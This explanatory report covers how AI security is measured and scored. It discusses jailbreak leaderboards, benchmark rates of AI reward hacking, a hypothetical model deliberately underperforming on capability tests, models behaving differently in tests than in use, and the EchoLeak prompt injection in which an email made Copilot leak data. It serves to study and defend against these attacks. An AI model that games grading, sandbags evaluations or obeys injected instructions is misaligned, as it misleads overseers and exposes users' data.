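In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report an experiment much like this one, run for FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These building blocks combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

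| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had zero successful attacks in 1,000. The calculation is fairly sound here because the attacks were randomly sampled, but it applies only to the pool they came from. A 0.3% success rate among 100 million combinations would still leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

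Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks and 46% of the expert-built ones succeeded, so a developer who knew only the random result would have underestimated a skilled attacker's success rate about 25-fold. Even the red-teamer didn't adapt to the models' answers, because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks due to their cost. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

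The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people labelled too, and 33% of those in biology. Some jailbreaks near the 75% threshold for counting as universal were therefore probably not counted. The misses can't have been spread evenly, because a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would then have seemed to work on only 67% of them, and the judges still found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

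Cost has an advantage over a severity score because it is measured in dollars, a real unit. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini costs almost five times as much as finding one for Grok, and CVSS scores don't allow that kind of comparison. Measuring cost or time also helps distinguish between systems that all break eventually. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

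The $14,000 figure needs more care than the other two. It is a statistical lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as how strong the safeguards are, so a longer search that also found nothing would have raised it. It also estimates the cost for attackers who use FAR.AI's tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". Attackers have to pay the search cost only once, because if somebody posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it for free.

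### Success rates and the number of tries

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes independent results on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan developed 12 of them with NVIDIA. It also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. The partnership evidently didn't guarantee good results for NVIDIA, since one of its models came last on prompt injection.

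iAfrica and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give these figures:

| Benchmark | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

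Reward hacking means exploiting a weakness in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Vulnerability scores wouldn't normally cover it because it has no attacker, but it matters a lot to anyone about to release an agent. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, which is few for a general claim. If they were a random sample of real tasks, a model that never cheated in them might still cheat in 11% of other scenarios.

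The 2.3% success rate for prompt injection is for up to 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success and none affected another, the rate would rise to about 14% within 100 attempts. Repeated attempts mattered even more in a 2025 competition that Gray Swan organised. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports success in 20% to 60% of cases with one query, and in nearly all cases after ten. It also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks is about 3.4%. The two rates must use different denominators, so if a release rule didn't specify one, the same system could pass with one rate and fail with the other.

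Some proposals turn such rates into release checks. Cisco suggests blocking a deployment if the model has become less resistant to the most important kinds of attack. This check would catch a change like the one from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, which no longer had universal jailbreaks for biology but had as many or more in the other four areas. But it would also pass a model that was no worse than an insecure predecessor.

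MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, measures how far a model's rate of acceptable answers drops under attack. This measure is useful for studying jailbreaks, but using it as a release rule would favour models that behave badly even when not under attack. A model that drops from 60% acceptable answers to 50% has a smaller drop than one that goes from 99% to 79%. MLCommons does not intend the result as a final score.

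### Capability thresholds

A developer can also ask how much harm a model could do if every safeguard failed. Capability thresholds are attractive because if a model can't do a dangerous task, no jailbreak will enable it to, including jailbreaks nobody has found.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form of these commitments, which is that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model if necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR, which evaluates AI models, has a template for developers well behind the frontier, who can base a safety claim largely on low scores in capability tests.

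Capability thresholds can affect decisions before anyone has found a flaw. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyber capability, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported.

A threshold is relevant to Flaw B, the jailbreak that helps a user find an unknown bug, because that jailbreak would hardly matter if the model were bad at finding bugs. A threshold is useless for Flaw A, since any chatbot can read out an order.

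Developers still have to decide where to set the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline, which may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead, with a moving one, which may let risk grow gradually ("risk creep"). CJS has the same difficulty with capability gain. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits in OpenAI's latest proposal could change as safeguards improve, and the first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would be easy to compare across developers, but it is a poor measure of danger.

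Capability tests can also give misleadingly low results. In a hypothetical scenario for safety cases, Anthropic describes a model whose developers can't rule out that it deliberately underperforms on them. Timm and colleagues note that the leading models have begun to cross their developers' high-risk thresholds. Once a model crosses such a threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to do harm and has to show that the safeguards work.

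### What goes into a safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in one structured argument. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

The shop in flaw A could write a small one. It would claim that no customer can see another customer's orders through the chatbot. The argument would be that the order system checks who is logged in and returns only that person's orders, whatever the chatbot requests. The evidence would be the code for the check, results of tests that tried to bypass it, and logs of refused requests. The shop would also have to rule out other routes, such as a chatbot that remembers one customer's conversation and repeats it to the next.

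That argument doesn't rely on the chatbot behaving well, so an undiscovered prompt injection doesn't undermine it. In this way, a safety case can cover flaws that nobody has found. The developer in flaw B has no such barrier, because the harm is in the answer itself and the filters that check answers can also fail. The developer's safety case would have to rely on success rates, costs and capability tests, all of which are uncertain.

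*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It addresses companies that make the most advanced models, not those that build products on them, so the shop would be outside its scope.

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results.) The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures:

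- **Alignment.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should review training data by hand as well as with AI agents. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set limits that block further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with models from the training run, and test every outside service that the model could reach.
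- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect nearly all harmful actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should store the records so that nobody can alter them later.

These precautions are sensible, but they don't yet make an argument for release. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. They are also mostly a list of practices, and a developer could follow every one without stating how much risk is acceptable or showing that the remaining risk is lower. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

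OpenAI has since moved closer to a release rule. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing harm.

How much protection the layers add depends on whether the same attacks defeat them. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. A safety case would need evidence of how much these failures overlap. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so OpenAI would also have to show that a model could do little damage in that time.

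### Harm as a weight

Supporters of severity scores reasonably reply that a success rate ignores how much harm each success does. The Molotov cocktail instructions and a serious new cyberattack would each count as one success. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against a newsletter's assistant and 0.5% of the time against a hospital's. If a success at the hospital does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm per attempt is ten times as high there.

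Whole-system tests therefore need to weight results by severity. FAR.AI judged severity when it limited its test to five dangerous areas and had experts rate how harmful many of the requests were, but it then counted all requests equally. A more exact calculation would need weights that measure the amount of harm, and neither CVSS nor CJS provides them.

### Gaps in whole-system tests

Tests meant to cover the whole system often leave out much of it. FAR.AI sent its requests directly to the models as chat messages, without the tools and long tasks that agents have. Results for a model alone may be a poor guide to the product that customers use, because the rest of the product can make a large difference. When the security company SPLX tested GPT-5, the model scored 2.4% for security without safety instructions and 43.4% with a basic set, according to SC Media.

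Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Sharma, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, writes in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* that models may also behave safely in a test and differently in use.

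OpenAI ran into such a gap when it let some employees use a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. A developer with many such failures can't build tests for all of them at once, and severity is a reasonable way to choose where to start.

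## Whether AI severity scores are consistent and tell flaws apart

Any use of a severity score, even choosing which failure to fix first, requires that assessors give the same flaw roughly the same score and that flaws that differ a lot in harm get different scores. A scheme can meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, if assessors rated every flaw High, they would agree perfectly, but the scores would not distinguish serious flaws from minor ones.

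The common scale that 0din and Anthropic want for jailbreaks would help only if people applied it the same way. Analysts who score flaws in ordinary software already share a scale, but they often disagree on the scores.

### How often CVSS users disagree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score software flaws under version 3.1. The participants had 6.5 years of experience with CVSS on average. Each scored four flaws out of a set of eight, working from short written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on three metrics that experienced users had called contentious:

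| Metric | Flaw | How participants split |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | A malicious web page exploits Google Chrome | About 70% Network, 30% Local |
| Attack Vector | A malformed document exploits Adobe Acrobat | About 60% Local, 40% Network |
| User Interaction | The victim clicks a link that runs the attacker's code | 76% Required, 24% None |
| User Interaction | The attacker's code runs for anyone who visits a page | 58% Required, 42% None |
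| Scope | Five different flaws | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed, for each one |

Scope records whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. With a 60–40 split, two randomly chosen participants would agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they answered at random.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

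These flaws were harder to score than average because Wunder and colleagues chose ones that cause disagreement. But they cite a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi in which most of the flaws were randomly selected, and 38% of the ratings still differed in severity from those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A fairer objection is that people rarely score alone at work. Over half of the participants said that coworkers always or often review their scores. Review probably catches some mistakes, though it could also just spread the same habits within a company.

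Participants with more years of CVSS use were no more accurate, but those who consulted FIRST's documentation while scoring did somewhat better. About 30% of participants had never read it. Better training might therefore reduce the disagreement, although participants found the existing written guidance and examples for Scope confusing.

Two of the eight items were weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, such as a web server that reveals its software version. Under CVSS, a flaw without impact should score 0.0, but fewer than 10% of participants gave either item that score. One participant admitted to picking the Physical attack vector arbitrarily because it lowered the score to Low. Analysts could also work backward from a desired score with Flaw B, the bug-finding jailbreak. It scores 0.0 under the rules, but an analyst who thinks it is serious may choose an inaccurate value for one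 metric to get a score that looks right, and another analyst may do so with a different metric.

### EchoLeak's two scores

Scope also accounts for much of the gap between two official scores for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot leak the recipient's data. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical) and NIST's analysts scored it 7.5 (High), according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

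The two organisations agreed on six of the eight metrics. Microsoft rated Scope as Changed and the loss of integrity as Low, while NIST rated them Unchanged and None. The version 3.1 formula gives these scores for the four combinations:

| | Integrity: None | Integrity: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope: Unchanged** | 7.5 High (NIST) | 8.2 High |
| **Scope: Changed** | 8.6 High | 9.3 Critical (Microsoft) |

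Changing Scope alone adds 1.1 points and changing integrity alone adds 0.7. EchoLeak is Critical only if Microsoft is right about both.

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) gives NIST's reasons for its score. NIST's analysts found no sign that the attack crossed a security boundary, and no effect on integrity. The one-sentence public description of EchoLeak mentions only the disclosure of information. Microsoft knows how Copilot is built, so its analysts probably had facts that NIST's lacked. If so, the two scores differ more because of missing information than because of poor judgement. Customers have only the same public description, so they can't tell which score to believe.

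Microsoft and NIST often rate the same flaw differently, as they did with EchoLeak. NVD compared their ratings for 40 Microsoft flaws and found that 263 of the 320 metric values matched, or 82%. But a CVSS score depends on all eight metrics, and the two organisations agreed on all eight for only eight of the 40 flaws. They disagreed most about Scope, which Microsoft rated as Changed for 13 flaws, and NIST agreed on only one of those. NIST's analysts could presumably see Microsoft's ratings, so two teams working independently might agree even less.

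CVSS 4.0 replaced the Scope metric with direct ratings of the harm to subsequent systems. This may help, but analysts still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. The boundary is particularly hard to draw around an AI agent that reads email, searches files and calls other companies' tools.

Replacing the score with a decision tree doesn't remove the inconsistency either. According to the change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA recorded EchoLeak's technical impact as partial on 11 June 2025. The copy of CISA's record at GCVE, dated 14 June, lists the impact as total. Under the deadlines CISA introduced a year later, an agency would have 14 days to fix a comparable flaw on an exposed machine if the impact were partial, and three days if it were total.

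### Language models as assessors

NIST can't keep up with new CVEs by hand, which makes automated scoring attractive. A model might also apply the scoring rules more uniformly than 196 human scorers do.

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on more than 31,000 CVEs. The models had to choose the version 3.1 metrics for each CVE from its written description alone. The researchers withheld the CVE identifiers because a model might use them to recall the published score.

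The table compares the best model on six of the metrics with a baseline that always picks the most common value. The last column, calculated from NVD's 40 Microsoft flaws, shows how often NIST agreed with Microsoft.

| Metric | Baseline accuracy | Best model's accuracy | NIST's agreement with Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 87.5% |
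| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 75.0% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 87.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on Attack Vector, and GPT-5 was the most accurate on the other five metrics. On Attack Complexity, GPT-5 was less than one percentage point more accurate than the baseline of always choosing Low. On User Interaction, it beat the baseline for that metric by almost 26 points.

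The last column covers different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-5 matched the published value for Scope and User Interaction more often than NIST matched Microsoft. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the score in the CVE record, which may itself be wrong. If a model had given NIST's answer on EchoLeak, a test against Microsoft's score would have counted two errors.

If GPT-5's mistakes on these six metrics were independent, it would get all six right for only about 28% of CVEs. The true figure is probably higher, because a confusing description is likely to cause several mistakes at once.

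Jafarikhah and colleagues found that the models tended to misclassify the same CVEs, and that combining their answers improved the results only marginally. They attribute this to descriptions that are ambiguous or leave out necessary context. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Newer models may be more accurate, but no model can reliably supply a fact that the vendor left out.

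Scores based on code instead of a description depend less on the vendor's wording. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, gave models short pieces of vulnerable code and asked for a CVSS score. They recommend CodeLlama2-7B to companies that want a small model on their own machines. Its mean squared error was around 7, which corresponds to an error of about 2.6 points. The High band is 1.9 points wide, so errors this large would often put a flaw in the wrong band. The cloud model GPT-4o mini did substantially better, but using it means sending code to an outside provider.

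### Do the scores tell AI attacks apart?

Assessors can also appear to agree because a scheme leaves little room for their scores to differ. If EchoLeak's two scores went into the AIVSS formula, for an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 and no mitigation, Microsoft's 9.3 would become 9.8 and NIST's 7.5 would become 9.3. Both would be Critical, which would hide the disagreement over the severity band without resolving it. This is only an illustration, because OWASP accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores.

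In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) looked for this kind of sameness in older schemes. They collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types: jailbreaks that use access to the model's internals (white-box), jailbreaks that don't (black-box), prompt injection, evasion of a model's classifications, extraction of the model, inference about its training data, and poisoning or backdoors.

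The researchers had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI rate every attack under CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD averages five ratings out of 10, and the OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their answers.

The study measured variation in numerical factors with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, the eight black-box jailbreaks got six 8s and two 9s for Damage under DREAD. The mean is 8.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the coefficient is about 5%. For factors with named values, the study used entropy, which is zero when every attack has the same value and one bit when the attacks are split evenly between two values.

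| Scheme | Factors that varied little | Factors that varied more |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage (mostly 7 to 9), Exploitability, Affected Users, Discoverability | Reproducibility, for some types of attack |
| CVSS | Attack Vector (Network for 55 of 56), Privileges Required, User Interaction | Attack Complexity |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Skill Level, Motivation, Opportunity, Ease of Exploit | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability |
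| SSVC | Exploitation (proof of concept for 53 of 56), Automatable, Value Density | Technical Impact and Public-Safety Impact, slightly |

CVSS's three impact metrics differed between types of attack but were mostly constant within a type. Model extraction, for instance, harmed only confidentiality. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing schemes are inadequate for attacks on language models and call for metrics that cover effects such as misinformation and loss of trust.

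Little variation in the scores is a defect only if the attacks really differ in severity, and the study doesn't measure that independently. Some of the similarity also comes from the choice of attacks, since attacks from research papers usually have a proof of concept and attacks on online models usually come over a network.

The overall CVSS scores varied much more than most of the individual metrics. The eight poisoning and backdoor attacks scored from 5.3 to 9.3, with three rated Medium, four High and one Critical. CVSS therefore separated these attacks, though nobody knows whether it ranked them in the right order. The other schemes separated them less. The OWASP Risk Rating put seven of the eight in its Critical band, and SSVC put seven in its most urgent category.

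Some of the published figures also contain errors. The highest coefficient reported for DREAD is 21%, for the reproducibility of prompt injections, but the eight listed ratings give about 15%. One black-box jailbreak is listed with a CVSS score of 5.4 (Medium), but the formula gives 3.7 (Low) for its listed vector. These errors make the exact numbers less reliable but don't change the general pattern.

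### What a panel of models can't show

The study can't show whether human assessors would agree, since its assessors were models. It can't show how well the models agreed either, because the researchers intervened when the answers looked wrong. They corrected GPT-4o's misunderstanding of Discoverability, and its rating fell from 8 to 5. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings under the OWASP scheme, they asked it for "objective and distinct evaluations", and it changed three of the ratings. They shouldn't have asked for distinct ratings in a study of whether scores vary. Averaging three answers, by contrast, tends to reduce variation by pulling extreme ratings towards the middle.

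Before the main study, the researchers compared the models' ratings with published ratings for nine older CVEs. The models' CVSS vectors matched in full for seven of the nine, but their SSVC answers matched in full for only one. CVSS scores for old flaws are widely available online, so the models may have memorized them. SSVC ratings are much rarer online, so the poor SSVC result may better indicate how the models rate new flaws.

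The 56 items were also attack techniques, not flaws in particular systems. The harm a prompt injection does depends on what the system can access. The injection in Flaw A would leak nothing if the shop's chatbot couldn't look up orders. An assessor who knows only the technique has to assume what the system can access, and the three models' scores may well rest on similar assumptions. Scores for real deployments could vary much more.

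### A study that would settle the question

AI-specific schemes need separate tests of consistency. AIVSS inherits any disagreement about the CVSS score. It also adds ten ratings, and a half-step difference in one of them can change the severity band. Results from CJS and the Frontier Model Forum's framework depend on which other tools the assessor knows about. JEF relies mostly on counts, so it should be more consistent.

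A useful study would recruit security analysts with no stake in any of the schemes to score the same set of AI flaws. The set should include leaks, hijacked agents and jailbreaks, each with a description of the affected system. Some flaws should come in pairs that differ in one important respect, such as the same injection in a read-only chatbot and in an agent that can make payments. Each analyst would score every flaw alone, using each scheme that covers it, and would score some flaws again months later, as in Wunder and colleagues' follow-up.

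The researchers should measure agreement by severity band, since OWASP advises against treating the decimals as meaningful. Simple percentages would mislead, because two assessors who each put 90% of flaws in High and the rest in Medium at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

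To test whether the scores tell flaws apart, a separate panel could compare pairs of flaws by the harm they would do, without using any scoring scheme. FIRST's experts did something similar when they built CVSS 4.0. If the panel judged one flaw in a pair more harmful, a scheme that put both in the same severity band would fail this test, even if its assessors agreed with each other.

Half the assessors should get one-sentence descriptions like EchoLeak's and the other half full technical reports, which for CJS should include test results from other models. If only the assessors with short descriptions disagreed, vendors could fix much of the problem by disclosing more. If those with full reports also disagreed, the schemes' definitions would need rewriting. If the assessors agreed on the individual ratings but the bands didn't match the panel's comparisons, the problem would be the formula.

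## Whether a score threshold can carry a compliance sign-off

Disagreement between scorers matters to an auditor only when it changes whether a flaw passes or fails. EchoLeak has two scores, 9.3 and 7.5. Under a rule against open Critical flaws, it fails at 9.3 but passes at 7.5. Under a rule that fails any flaw scored 4.0 or higher, it fails with either score.

Most rules that apply to AI systems don't mention a score. A few set a score threshold, some forbid known or exploitable flaws without using a score, and others require risk management, testing or an audit.

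### The payment-card standard fails a scan at 4.0

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, has the clearest threshold. An approved vendor must scan the organisation's internet-facing systems at least once every three months. According to *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, an FAQ from PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, an external scan generally passes if it finds no flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. It must also find nothing that fails automatically, such as a default password. Since 4.0 is the bottom of the Medium band, only Low flaws may stay open.

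The rule is already in force. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, the current version dates from June 2024 and its last delayed requirements took effect on 31 March 2025.

One failing finding fails the whole scan, as Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* explains. The organisation then repairs the flaw and has the vendor scan again. New flaws often appear in the meantime, so PCI SSC also accepts a set of scans that together show the organisation found and fixed every applicable flaw within the three months.

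The threshold has exceptions. PCI SSC's *How would an identified Denial of Service (DoS) vulnerability affect a company's* (2012) tells scanning vendors not to count a flaw that affects only availability as a failure, whatever its score, because an outage doesn't expose card data. A prompt injection that only took a shop's chatbot offline could therefore score 7.5 and still pass. PCI SSC (2017) also lets a scanning vendor re-rank a flaw if it disagrees with the CVSS score or confirms that the risk is lower in the customer's environment.

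PCI DSS, the standard best known for its CVSS threshold, applies that threshold only to what an outsider can reach. In Holloway and Bloomfield's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, two of the PCI council's standards managers explain that an organisation ranks the flaws inside its network itself and may reject an outside source's ranking. It must patch the internal flaws it ranks as critical within a month, but it sets its own deadlines for the others.

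### The Cyber Resilience Act forbids known exploitable flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

Annex I of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, requires manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The annex sets no minimum severity. A flaw counts as exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions, so exploitability, rather than severity, determines whether a known flaw breaches the requirement.

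This removes the argument over whether a flaw scores 3.9 or 4.0, but it raises two others. The manufacturer has to decide what is exploitable in practice, and that is far from obvious for a prompt injection that works one time in fifty. The requirement also applies "on the basis of" the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Springlex's *Annex I Essential cybersecurity requirements* includes the legal definition of that risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its likelihood. A CVSS base score covers only part of the size of the loss and doesn't measure its likelihood.

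### Rules that ask for a process

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists attacks that developers must guard against where relevant, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but it does not set a score threshold. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

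If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and its manufacturer meets that Act's Annex I requirements and documents this, the law treats the system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. The system must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models assess severe risks, define in advance the level of risk they would accept, have the model evaluated and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The legal duties behind the code have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Because the developer sets its own acceptance criteria, an auditor has to judge whether the criteria are sensible as well as whether the developer met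 them.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and organises the work under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. OWASP presents an AIVSS score as one data point for Measure, which fairly describes how a score fits into rules of this type. Illinois SB 315 is a state-level example of the same approach.

### FedRAMP gives up its CVSS rating

FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US agencies, used to base compliance requirements on severity scores, as PCI DSS does. Its older scanning rules required providers to use the CVSS version 3 base score from the National Vulnerability Database as a flaw's original risk rating, if the flaw had one. Providers then had 30 days to mitigate high-risk flaws and 90 days to mitigate moderate ones.

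The new rules contain no CVSS threshold. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider judges whether someone is likely to exploit the flaw and whether an attack can reach it from the internet. It also rates the likely effect on government customers from N0 (almost certainly none) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). These answers determine the deadline in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). Certifications come in classes A to D, and the deadlines for class C are:

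| Rating | Likely exploitable, reachable | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The provider repairs N0 and N1 flaws during routine work if it thinks this is necessary. The deadlines in the table are recommendations, and a provider can meet one by reducing the flaw to a lower rating without removing it. If a flaw is not fully mitigated after 192 days, the provider must list it as "accepted" and explain why.

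These rules are therefore closest to those that require a process. They still use severity, but the provider rates it for its own service. They also partly resemble rules about known flaws, since providers should fix anything in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by CISA's due dates.

FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, but brought the deadline forward to 7 December 2026 after CISA issued Directive 26-04. It called the monthly scans that most providers relied on "insufficient". A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. FedRAMP still has a hard pass or fail, but it depends on whether the provider follows the process.

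### The crosswalk between AIVSS and AIUC-1

OWASP's crosswalk matches entries in AIVSS with related entries in AIUC-1, the compliance standard for AI agents. An auditor who reads an AIVSS finding about an agent's memory could use the crosswalk to look up the AIUC-1 requirements on the same subject.

OWASP describes the crosswalk as a direct mapping for risk assessment and compliance work, but mentions no AIVSS score that an agent must stay below to meet AIUC-1. Matching entries wouldn't produce such a limit. Someone would have to set one, for example by deciding that an agent with an open finding at 7.1 fails, and justify that number.

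OWASP compared AIUC-1 with its list of the top ten risks for agents and identified eight priority areas where the standard may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity and containment while the agent runs. An agent could meet every current requirement and still have a serious weakness in one of those areas. Low severity scores on the findings that the standard does cover wouldn't reveal that weakness.

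### Why auditors like a number

A threshold is easy to check because the auditor needs only a list of findings and their scores, and software can do the comparison. Under Article 15, by contrast, the auditor has to understand the system well enough to judge whether its security is "appropriate", and a second auditor may reasonably disagree.

A score threshold also makes organisations comparable. Two shops that run the same vulnerable web server get the same result, however well their security managers argue. Neither can offset the flaw with good results elsewhere, because one failing finding fails the whole scan.

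A threshold is hard to get around if someone else decides on the exceptions. Tenable, whose scanner performs PCI scans, lets customers dispute a finding on the grounds that the scanner made a mistake or that another safeguard reduces the risk. The customer must give a technical and business justification, which a certified engineer at the scanning vendor accepts or rejects. The customer pays that vendor, which isn't ideal, but this is still a stronger check than letting the customer approve its own exceptions.

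The 4.0 line also has the advantage of being low. Assessors often disagree about whether a flaw is High or Critical, but either rating fails PCI DSS. A gate at 7.0 or 9.0 would have many more disputed flaws near its boundary, especially under AIVSS, which pushes scores upwards.

These advantages depend on a supply of findings and scores that the audited organisation doesn't control. For ordinary software, a scanner recognises a known flaw and looks up its published score. According to Qualys' *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*, the company imports scores from NIST's database and assigns its own when a flaw has no CVE. Scanning vendors will probably have to assign their own scores more often now that NIST scores fewer flaws. A flaw in an AI agent's behaviour usually has no published score.

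AIVSS mostly leaves the scoring to the organisation itself. OWASP suggests that a security lead run the assessment, the agent's developers supply the technical facts and the system's owners define acceptable risk. It says outside auditors can use the method too, but they would depend heavily on what those people told them.

### How a score can come down before an audit

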